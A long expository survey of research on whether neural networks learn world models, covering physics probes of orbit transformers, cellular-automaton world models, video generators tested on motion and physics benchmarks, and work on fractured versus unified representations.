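Liu and colleagues chose a context of two steps because they already knew that the law was second-order. They describe their three assumptions (smooth space, stability against small errors and dependence on the recent past) as simple and general, and much of physics does satisfy them. But the right length of context depends on the problem, and their repair worked on an easier problem than the original one. Every orbit in their data had the same star, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' data ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. When the mass varies, the same two positions can lead to different third ones, so a network would need at least one more position to work out how strongly the star pulls.

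The evidence for a Newtonian model is also limited, because it comes from linear probes alone. The network probably uses the force, since the force is the only part of the two-step formula that is not a simple weighted sum of the inputs. For the same reason, finding it is less surprising than finding a board inside Othello-GPT. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network to see whether the orbit changed, and they did not repeat the inductive bias probe. They speculate that a Newtonian model would generalise much further beyond its training data than a Keplerian one.

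Other researchers have supplied far more knowledge of physics. They use physics-informed networks, which have known physical laws built into their design or training. For example, a Hamiltonian neural network learns a function for a system's total energy and derives the motion from it, which keeps the energy constant.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, built Newton's laws of motion, but not his law of gravity, into a graph neural network. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network calculated an interaction for each pair of bodies, with equal and opposite effects on the two, as Newton's third law requires. It then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by a number it learned for that body. Newton's second law gives acceleration as force divided by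 mass, so the interactions had to act as forces and the learned numbers as masses.

Symbolic regression on the interactions recovered Newton's law of gravity. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's calculation with the recovered formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula's orbit predictions were also better than the network's predictions, which began to drift from the true orbits after several months.

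This result is stronger than Liu and colleagues' in some ways, because it gives an explicit formula, includes the masses and comes from real observations. But the network did not have to learn that forces exist. Lemos and colleagues say their success was "only possible through the use of inductive biases", and they also chose coordinates and units that made the law easier to learn.

### The same assumptions in another world

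Ziming Liu, lead author on the repair, has since tested similar assumptions on cellular automata, which are grids of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and the number of black cells among its eight neighbours. There are 18 combinations of colour and number, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) trained networks on half of the rules and tested them on the rest. The networks saw eight frames of an 8×8 grid and had to predict all 512 cells of the next eight frames correctly.

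This strict measure exposed errors that the usual one conceals. A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly under new rules but completed only 18.9% of the sequences. Small changes to the flow of information helped greatly:

- **Space.** A small transformer read the grid as a single line of cells, and simulated one well-known rule, the Game of Life, without error in 39.1% of tests. Encoding each cell's row and column separately raised this to 100%.
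- **Time.** To infer a new rule, a network must link each situation to the colour that followed it. A small transformer completed 25.8% of sequences under new rules. When each token also included the cell's surroundings in the previous frame, it completed 99.9%.
- **Stability.** A diffusion model that generated all eight frames together completed 42.2% of Game of Life sequences. Finishing each frame before starting the next raised this to 99.9% with the same parameters. The change made little difference for simulated billiards.

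The test on new rules is harder than the orbit test because the network has to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves from a few observations. The eight frames are the only evidence of the new rule, and a network restricted to the last two would lose most of it, so a short memory is not a general solution. Guo and Liu's change brings neighbouring frames together without discarding the earlier ones. A network that must infer the mass of an unfamiliar star also needs to keep some history.

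Some networks learned much of this without help. A standard four-layer transformer completed 85.6% of sequences under new rules, although larger ones did worse. Guo and Liu conclude that "structure buys reliability, not capability". But here too they chose the structure knowing that the rules depend only on neighbouring cells and the previous frame.

### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute the original diagnosis, arguing that the orbit network had learned approximate physics and that Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning destroyed that knowledge before they could measure it.

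Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size. They left its parameters unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activity. On 50 sets of solar systems outside the training distribution, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the calculation. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. Fine-tuning mainly changed the deeper layers and weakened their encoding of speed and distance.

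This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide what a network has learned, but the recovered physics is rough. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of 0.83 at best. The recovered formula adds a remainder to 1/r², whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. Internò and colleagues call their formula an approximation. The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that even their Keplerian network encoded the force with an R² of about 0.9.

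Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass, so the network could discard information needed elsewhere. This could explain the inaccurate force predictions in the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It does not explain the five nonsensical formulas, because the 9,000 systems used to produce them had stars of many different masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The original networks predicted simulations of exploding stars badly, and linear probes for internal energy had an average error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced this to 18%, apparently by training the network to predict internal energy during the test.

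The dispute also matters in practice because, if fine-tuning on a small dataset can erase the physics a foundation model has encoded, the model may fail at its new task even though it once held the information the task requires. Adjusting only the last layer of the orbit network did less damage, with a correlation of 0.65, but the linear probe on the unchanged network still did much better.

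## Whether video models learn the laws of physics

The orbit network received each planet's position directly, whereas a video model has to work out from pixels alone what the objects are, where they are and how fast they move. But the video model has far more data to learn from, because the internet has a vast number of videos of things falling, rolling and breaking.

### How a diffusion model makes a video

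Most video generators are diffusion models, like the image generators that drew circles and arrows. A separate network first compresses each training video into a much smaller array of numbers, V. The training program then mixes V with random noise ε:

Vₜ = √γₜ · V + √(1 − γₜ) · ε

The array is clean when γₜ is 1 and only noise when γₜ is 0. The model, usually a transformer, learns to separate the video from the noise at every level in between. To make a new video, it removes noise, guided by a text prompt, some opening frames or both. The compression network then turns the result back into pixels. In many designs the transformer processes patches from every frame at once, so it generates all the frames together and never calculates one moment from the moment before.

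OpenAI called its 2024 technical report on the video generator Sora "Video generation models as world simulators". The hope that video models can learn to simulate the world resembles Sutskever's argument about text, in that a model should predict video better if it represents the objects in front of the camera. According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this hope grew because leading models seemed to produce videos consistent with gravity, collisions and object permanence, although nobody had taught them any physics.

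Wang and colleagues also give two reasons for doubt. First, most video models keep no separate record of the state of the world and use the history of frames as their state. Language models meet the formal definition of a world model by the same shortcut. Second, if an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have represented gravity, or it may have followed a prompt that mentioned a falling apple.

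### Three simple motions

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided prompts and internet film altogether. (This is a different team from the Kang and colleagues who studied drift towards a constant output.) They trained video models from scratch on a two-dimensional simulator with three scenes:

- one ball moves sideways at a constant speed;
- two balls of different sizes and speeds meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy;
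- one ball starts with a sideways speed and falls in a parabola.

In the training videos, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers chose radii or speeds outside these ranges, such as a speed of 5. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program then located each ball by its colour, calculated its speed from frame to frame and compared this with the true speed:

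error = average of |generated velocity − true velocity| over all balls and usable frames

Locating a ball by its pixels is slightly inaccurate, so even the simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010 for constant motion, and no model could be expected to do better.

On new videos within the training range, bigger models and more data brought the error close to this floor. For constant motion, the error was 0.022 for a model with 22 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos, and 0.012 for one with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million. Outside the range, the larger model's error was 0.427, which is about 35 times its error inside the range and about a tenth of the top training speed. Scaling did not reliably reduce this error: as the number of training videos rose from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million, a medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.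 A model with 456 million parameters did no better. Collisions and parabolas showed the same pattern, with errors at least ten times as high outside the range as inside it.

Motion at constant velocity follows a very simple law, in which the next position is 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁, the straight-line part of the formula for orbits. This function is linear in the ball's position, and feedforward networks extrapolate linear functions well. But the video model receives compressed pixels instead of positions, and in compressed pixels the same motion is a complicated change to many numbers. Xu and colleagues' results therefore don't guarantee that the model will extrapolate it correctly.

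The models could fill narrow gaps in the training data but struggled with wide ones. When the training videos only included speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, balls that started at a speed between these ranges tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap, or moved some of the training videos into the middle of it without adding any, the models handled most of the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, the models did well on pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs outside the convex hull of the training data. The hull is a better guide here than it is for photographs, because only a few quantities vary, but it is still imperfect, since the missing middle speeds also lay inside the hull and the models failed on them when the gap was wide.

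### Imitation of the closest example

Kang and colleagues propose that their models imitate the most similar training video, which they call "case-based" generalisation. A model that had learned the law of inertia would instead keep any ball moving at its original speed.

Researchers trained two video models on balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4. The first saw balls moving only from left to right, while the second also saw mirror images of the same videos. Both then had to continue videos of slower balls. The first model made the balls move too fast, at speeds like those in its training data. The second sometimes made a ball reverse direction without hitting anything. A slow ball barely moves in the three frames the model was given, so a training video of a ball going the other way may be among the closest matches. The mirror images were physically correct, so they would not have caused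 this error in a model that had learned the law of motion.

In other tests, the researchers put two properties of an object, such as colour and shape, in conflict to see which one determines the match.

| Training videos | Opening frames in the test | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls, blue squares | Blue ball | It becomes a blue square |
| Small red balls, large blue balls | Large red ball | It stays red and shrinks |
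| Slow red balls, fast blue balls | Slow blue ball | It stays blue and speeds up |
| Slow balls, fast squares | Fast ball | It becomes a fast square |

Colour prevailed over shape in all 1,400 tests where the two conflicted. Across all comparisons, the researchers rank colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape. When every ball was red, so that colour and speed could not conflict, the speeds stayed correct.

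The ranking probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters almost all of its pixels, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. To test this, the researchers replaced the square with a ring, which needs many more pixel changes to become a ball. A red ring then sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring, so the models have no fixed rule that colour matters more than shape.

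These tests are also unusually hard, because colour predicts shape perfectly in the training videos. The image generators in the study of basic visual skills learned to separate colour from shape when they were given more varied examples. Even in Kang and colleagues' own tests, the models combined size and speed correctly in most cases when the test values were not at the extremes.

### New combinations of objects

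The researchers tested combinatorial generalisation in a more complex simulator, in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained the models on up to 60 others. The objects were too irregular for the automatic speed measurement, so ten people judged whether each video obeyed the laws of physics.

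| Parameters | Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

So scaling helped a great deal with new combinations but did not reliably help with new speeds and sizes. Kang and colleagues advise developers to collect more varied combinations rather than just more video. Their results suggest this but don't quite prove it, because each added combination also added 100,000 videos. They did not train a model on 6 million videos of only six combinations, which would have separated the effect of variety from that of volume.

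The two tests also set different standards. The judges went by first impressions, so they could notice a ball that vanished or a bar that broke in two, but probably not a ball moving 10% too fast. Some videos looked right but differed from the simulator, for instance when a one-pixel difference decided whether a ball would fit through a gap.

A video model can fail to combine events correctly, as expected if it imitates its training videos. A model trained on collisions, and separately on a red ball bouncing off a wall, correctly generated a collision next to the wall. When the bouncing videos contained no red ball, the red ball in the generated video sometimes disappeared after the collision.

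Extra information about the starting conditions didn't help the models with unfamiliar values. Supplying the initial state of a collision as numbers or as a sentence made no difference inside the training range. Outside it, numbers made the errors slightly larger and sentences made them much larger.

### Measured physics in large models

Developers train large video models on far more varied footage and seldom disclose all of it. As with the pretrained image generators, outsiders therefore cannot test extrapolation directly, but they can measure whether the generated videos obey the laws of physics.

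Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight models an opening picture and a description of an experiment, for 40 experiments ranging from pendulums to melting ice. With four attempts each, this produced 1,280 videos. Nobody knows the scale of a generated scene or the strength of its gravity, so the researchers chose relationships in which these cancel. A ball thrown at speed v and angle θ reaches a height H and lands at a distance R:

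H = v² sin²θ / 2g and R = v² sin 2θ / g, so H/R = tan θ / 4

For a ball thrown at 45°, the ratio of maximum height to range (H/R) is 1/4, whatever the speed and gravity. Software tracks the ball and calculates the difference e between the measured ratio and 1/4. The formula 1/(1 + |e|/a) converts most measurements into scores, where a is a tolerance set by the researchers. For this ratio a is 0.10, so a throw with H/R = 0.35 scores one half.

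Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, had the best overall score, 57.76 out of 100, ahead of MiniMax H3 with 54.89. The weakest, CogVideoX1.5-5B, scored 18.81. The average hides very different results:

| Experiment | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Water settles to one level in connected vessels | 93.09 | 99.01 |
| A mirror reflects a beam of light | 0.00 | 96.15 |
| A ball falls from rest | 18.03 | 34.54 |
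| A ball hits a resting ball of equal mass | 4.97 | 26.06 |
| Floating ice melts with a stone inside | 0.00 | 15.00 |

The connected-vessels test requires only a correct final arrangement, which a model could reproduce from pictures of similar vessels, whereas the free-fall test requires the right acceleration throughout the fall. All the free-fall videos passed an automatic check that the ball stayed visible and continuous, so the low scores come from errors in the motion. If the software measured every video properly, even the best result corresponds to an error of roughly 30%.

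The score is not a percentage of physical laws obeyed. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, gives each video a consistency mark C, and the physics mark P counts only if C is at least 80:

score = 0.15 C + 0.85 P if C ≥ 80, and 0.15 C otherwise

A smooth video with no correct physics can therefore get 15 points, more than the 12 or so given to a video with perfect physics and a consistency mark of 79. A measurement that the software cannot complete usually counts as zero, even though the failure may not mean that the model broke any law. This affects the harder experiments most, where only 57% of videos passed the consistency check.

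Gao and colleagues tested the software on 480 animations with correct physics, which received an average score of 97.53. This is strong evidence that the software works on clean animations, which are easier to track than realistic film. The software agreed with a human judge on 52% of comparisons between videos, while two human judges agreed with each other on 57%. Its ranking of models is therefore more informative when their scores differ by a lot than when they are close.

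A second benchmark, *Apple-π* (2026), covers mechanics only but includes situations in which one law takes over from another, such as a ball that rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. Its 400 cases put masses, angles and speeds as labels on the first frame. The model has to copy the labels, isolate the objects, choose the right formula, show the scene at a stated moment and finally generate the whole motion. The scores run from 0 to 1:

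| Video model | Gravity | Momentum | Newton's first law | Several laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.389 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.235 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.200 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.183 |

Three of the five models scored lowest on chains of laws. Chaining requires a model to carry the ball's position and velocity from the first stage into the second, so a model that only recognises typical scenes should struggle with it. But the other two models scored lower on gravity alone than on chains, and the scores combine reading and formula questions with questions about motion.

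This mixture is the benchmark's main weakness as a test of physics. A video model has to write its chosen formula legibly in the last frame, so poor lettering can look like ignorance of the law. VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.923 for copying labels and 0.001 for formulas. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades much of the output. The motion scores, which measure how closely each video matches the correct trajectory, depend less on lettering. They are even lower, at 0.315 for Seedance 2.0 and 0.160 for Google's Veo 3.1. Difficulty reading the labels does not explain these low scores, because supplying the same quantities in the prompt barely changed Veo's average.

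### Surprise at a film run backwards

Developmental psychologists work out what babies expect by observing what surprises them. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to video models. It takes 1,232 real clips, adds the same noise to the forward and reversed versions of each, and measures how well each model removes the noise. A larger error means, roughly, that the model gives the video a lower probability. A model that represents the normal order of events should make larger errors on the reversed versions. The first score is the share of clips where the reversed version produces the larger error.

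Guessing would give 50%, and people reached 79.08%. The best of 13 open models, LTX-Video-2B, reached 58.86%.

Reversal can look odd without upsetting any cause, as when a car drives backwards along a road. The researchers therefore had a vision-language model pick out clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, and calculated a second score:

causal index = score on clips with cause and effect − score on other clips

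The index was 8.67 percentage points for people and 5.91 for the best model, Wan2.1-14B. LTX-Video-2B had an index of −0.20, so its lead on the first score did not come from special sensitivity to causes. Larger models tended to rank higher on the two scores combined.

The results for separate groups of clips raise a doubt about the method. HunyuanVideo scored 86.5% on human actions but 25.8% on general scenes from daily life. A model that did not represent the direction of time would score about 50%, but HunyuanVideo gave the backwards version the higher probability in about three-quarters of the daily scenes. Some other property of the clips, perhaps how the amount of movement or detail changes over time, must strongly affect the error. Subtracting one group of clips from another removes such effects only if they are equally common in both. However, the method's ranking of the models agreed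 fairly well with the judgements of 40 people who compared videos generated by the models.

The test also measures something other than knowledge of the laws of mechanics. Newton's laws hold equally well when time runs backwards, so a frictionless collision played in reverse breaks none of them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails on such events. The method also needs access to a model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed commercial models.

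### The case for video models as general reasoners

Researchers at Google DeepMind are much more optimistic in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They argue that video models are becoming general-purpose systems for vision, as language models did for text. They tested Veo 3 "zero-shot", meaning on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. They gave it a picture and an instruction, and treated the eight-second video it produced as the answer. They also compared it with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, to show how quickly the models were improving.

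The paper mainly claims that this ability exists, and one capable model's success is enough to show that. Such success is hard to explain if video models can only replay whole training clips. The success is compatible with low scores on physics, because a model can solve many visual puzzles and still give a falling ball the wrong acceleration. However, Veo passes each prompt through a rewriter before generating the video, and the researchers treated the two as a single system, so some of the reasoning may happen in text.

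Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* The model was promising over short stretches, for example in keeping the positions and movements of objects consistent, but weaker at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They called video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but thought they might be useful alongside other systems.

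Newer models have been trained for such tasks, with mixed results. VBVR-Wan2.2 is a version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned on video reasoning problems. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it scored 95.75 on reflected light, while an ordinary Wan2.2 model scored 0. On a bouncing ball, however, it scored 0 and the ordinary model scored 85.66. Both zeros came from failed consistency checks. Their overall scores were close, at 37.79 and 35.66.

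### From the simulator to internet video

Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in the training data. However, their largest model had 456 million parameters and was trained only on moving shapes, while the larger Wan models have 14 billion and were trained on real film. Internet video contains balls of many sizes and speeds, so many requests that would lie outside the simulator's range are ordinary cases or new combinations for a commercial model, and scaling helped with both.

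In one direct attempt to close the gap, the researchers took Stable Video Diffusion, a model pretrained on internet videos, and fine-tuned it on videos of the ball moving at constant speed.

| Model | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

Pretraining evidently did not give this model a law of inertia that survived fine-tuning. But narrow fine-tuning may have damaged what the model knew, as Internò and colleagues argue for the orbit network, and the researchers did not test the model's grasp of motion before fine-tuning it. They attribute the failure to the large difference between internet video and plain coloured shapes. This result comes from one older model under these conditions, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

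The free-fall scores are a better guide, and they reveal a problem that the simulator study did not. No model scored above 35, even though falling objects must be among the most common events on film. The small models in the simulator study were almost perfect within their training range, but the simulator kept gravity, scale and frame rate fixed in every parabola. Real film mixes close-ups, distant shots and slow motion, so a ball can cross the screen at almost any rate. A model has to infer the scale and the speed of the film before it can apply a law of falling, and wide coverage alone has not been enough for that.

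## Whether standard training splits concepts into pieces

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in how well they could learn anything new. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that standard training tends to produce the kind that is worse at learning new things. They call the internal organisation of these networks a "fractured entangled representation" and doubt that more data and computing power will reliably fix it.

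Fracture means a network holds one concept in several disconnected copies and uses each copy in a different context. Entanglement means concepts that should be independent interfere with one another. In a unified, factored representation, the network holds each concept once, uses it wherever it applies, and can change it without affecting the others.

In the lift, for example, a fractured model might have one rule for pressing "up" after another "up" and a separate rule for pressing "up" after "down". Suppose an engineer rewires the lift to move two floors at a time, and the learner sees this only when pressing "up" after another "up". It would correct the first rule but not the second. If the model were also entangled, the correction might spoil its predictions for "down".

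### A network that draws one picture

The main evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws a single picture. Such a network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour:

(h, s, v) = f(x, y, d)

Here x and y run from −1 to 1, d is the distance from the centre, and h, s and v are the hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel of a 256×256 grid produces the picture, which therefore shows all of the network's behaviour on that grid. Researchers can draw the activity of any internal unit in the same way.

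The units use several activation functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A unit that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 gives about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later units receive x only through this unit, their output is the same on the left and right, so the network needs to represent symmetry only once.

Kumar and colleagues took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, from the website Picbreeder. Visitors saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered or combined the networks behind those pictures to make the next 15. NEAT starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further, and the site set no target. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th rounds, and looked like a face before they looked like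 a skull. Kenneth Stanley, one of the paper's four authors, helped create both NEAT and Picbreeder.

For comparison, the researchers needed an ordinarily trained network that drew the same skull. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce the error, got stuck in all three attempts on the evolved network's irregular wiring. They therefore converted the network to a standard layered form, in which each layer receives input only from the one before. Where a connection had skipped layers, they added units that passed its value along unchanged. The converted network computed exactly the same picture. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match every pixel, which produced a skull that looked the same as the original.

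### Inside the two skulls

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Separate units draw the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The retrained network's units draw irregular, finely detailed patches that differ from left to right. The left and right halves of its patterns match only in the final output, after 12 layers.

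Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. They call this a weight sweep.

| Picture | Evolved network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Single weights open the mouth or make an eye wink | Changes distort the skull |
| Butterfly | The wings change together | Changes often break the symmetry |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem and leaves the apple alone | The stem changes along with the apple's size |

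The researchers judged these changes by eye. They chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also released the full set, so others can check the selection.

The unusual activation functions do not explain the disorder, because networks built only from ReLU units looked disorganised too. To check whether the retrained skull was orderly along directions that combine many units, as the board was in Othello-GPT, the researchers redrew its activity along the directions of greatest variation. It looked slightly tidier but still nothing like the evolved network. When they varied weights in random combinations, the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, while the retrained one still broke up.

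### From fracture to poor generalisation

On subjects with little training data, a network has to apply principles it learned elsewhere. If it holds a principle in separate pieces, each tied to its own context, none of them may apply to the new case. Kumar and colleagues expect this to hurt generalisation most at the edge of human knowledge, where people have written little.

The skull experiment tests only the first part of this argument. It shows that gradient descent can produce a disorganised network with perfect outputs, and that small changes to such a network rarely give anything useful. It does not test generalisation, because the retraining data included every pixel of the picture.

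For large models, the paper relies on behaviour and on other researchers' findings, including the heuristics found in Othello and arithmetic models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These examples are weak evidence of fracture, because a network with a single procedure for drawing hands could still fail on apes if it had seen few pictures of their hands.

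GPT-4 answered the counting question correctly for every kind of object. Kumar and colleagues accept that it may have unified its ways of adding, but say it may instead have learned enough separate ways to cover the cases. Correct answers therefore cannot refute their hypothesis. Only examining the network's internal activity could, and nobody has a measure of fracture that works on a large language model.

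*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Stanley and another of the original authors, describes the newer evidence as mixed. It cites a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when prompts were changed without altering their meaning. But several groups have found simple, regular structures inside language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. The team suggests that models may form unified representations of topics that are well covered in training and fractured representations of the rest.

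### A test of forgetting

Kumar and colleagues also predicted that a fractured, entangled network would be harder to teach. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

Their simplest case is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. A network designed by hand can draw it with two units and a shared slope k:

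f(x) = k · [ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)]

The researchers fine-tuned networks on only the right arm of the graph, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. After many cycles, they measured the error on the left arm. In the hand-built network, changing k moves both arms, so restoring the right arm also restores the left. In a network trained from scratch, the same units can affect both arms, and changes that fit the right arm may distort the left.

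The unified networks forgot substantially less, here and with Picbreeder images. Training new networks to imitate the unified networks' internal activity also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the unified networks forgot less because of the representation itself.

The test is better evidence of entanglement than of fracture. A network that computes a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x) is fractured, because it has a separate slope for each arm. Yet it would forget nothing, since training on the right half leaves b unchanged. It would instead fail to apply the new slope it learned there to the left arm.

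Unified networks resist forgetting only when the new data suit the way they are organised. A lopsided V would break the shared slope, and too large a change in k can break it too. Lehman and Stanley also point out that the data may allow several unified representations. Between −1 and 1, a repeating zigzag fits the data as well as a V does, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

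### Proposed fixes

Kumar and colleagues suspect that Picbreeder's networks are orderly because the search had no fixed target. In a 2011 experiment they cite, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as set targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, so NEAT alone does not explain the order. There is no established way to train large models with open-ended search, meaning search without a fixed goal. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the visitors, but its aim was to recreate the conditions of the search, not the quality of the networks.

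The order of learning may matter too, since the images that evolved into the skull were symmetric before they had eyes. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may form makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. Kumar and colleagues think a better order could help, but they doubt that anyone could work out the right one for everything on the internet. They also suggest, but have not tried, training one network on many skulls to see whether it eventually unifies its representations of the two halves.

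Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), who were not part of the original team, tested the effect of architecture in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, randomised the weights on those connections and retrained them. Gradient descent then produced partly symmetrical units, so some of Picbreeder's advantage comes from the wiring. They also reached similar wiring from an ordinary dense network by repeatedly finding pairs of units in a layer with nearly the same activity, removing one of each pair and retraining the rest. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

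They measured the result with a score:

score = weights that can change slightly while the picture stays recognisable ÷ all non-zero weights

A vision-language model judged whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored 0. The score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and dropped quickly with more or fewer layers. The score is a rough measure, since a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

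Sheppard and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed what the network trains to do. They added an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. In one version, it squeezes each unit's whole picture into two numbers. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones, so the main network trains to reduce

total error = task error + λ · rebuilding error

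where λ sets the strength of the pressure towards regularity. The autoencoder itself learns only from the activity it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns it is meant to discourage.

With this addition, some networks drew the butterfly using visibly more regular and symmetrical units. The results depended on the random starting weights, and the networks with more regular units drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

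The team also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks often learn the training half quickly and solve the other half only much later, a delay called grokking. The table shows how long the networks took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. All of them also used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. In these runs the autoencoder compressed the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each element draws on the others.

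| Addition to weight decay | Median training steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Autoencoder for each layer, left random | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Autoencoder for each layer, trained | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Autoencoder for each connection, left random | Over 150,000 | 1 of 8 |
| Autoencoder for each connection, trained | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

The unseen problems are new combinations of familiar numbers, so the method does make combinatorial generalisation appear sooner. Part of the speed-up may come from simple compression, since even a random autoencoder helped in the layer version. Each step also takes more compute because there is a second network to train. The researchers tuned their method by trial and error but chose a weight-decay setting that gave a steady baseline of about 100,000 steps, so the speed-up over the best weight decay could be smaller. The version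 that handles each connection separately can't be used for language because it needs a fixed slot for every possible input.

### Small networks and human taste

A network trained on one image of a skull gets no information about how skulls vary, so nothing in its training favours a weight that opens the mouth when changed over one that scrambles the teeth. A large model trains on many faces with open and closed mouths, and that variety may lead it to learn separate, reusable parts. The image generators that Sethi and colleagues built combined colours and shapes correctly after training on enough pairings.

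Picbreeder's visitors also selected, indirectly, for the quality that the weight sweeps measure. Each new generation came from small changes to existing networks, and a network whose changes looked good was more likely to have descendants. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that the site favoured networks whose variations people found compelling. Gradient descent did not reward good variations, so the sweeps compare a network selected for them with one trained only to match pixels. The comparison still proves that a better-organised network exists for the same picture, but it is much weaker evidence about how badly ordinary training performs when variation is part of the task.

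The pictures are also unusual because each came from a search through compact networks. Do and colleagues raised this concern and applied their pruning method to pictures from other sources. They again found symmetrical units and meaningful weight sweeps, though the effect was weaker for scenes with varied backgrounds. All of this work on pictures used simple feedforward networks, and the transformer that learned division had only two layers.

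### Whether large models converge

Huh and colleagues gave a more hopeful account of scale in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that networks develop more similar representations as they grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, which suggests that they approach a shared statistical model of reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis rests on the idea that pictures and text are different projections of the same world, so networks that model either one well should end up with similar representations.

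Two networks' latent spaces have different axes, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same items. They might give photographs to one network and the matching captions to another, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If four of the ten match, the agreement for that item is 0.4. Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including how far apart distant items are.

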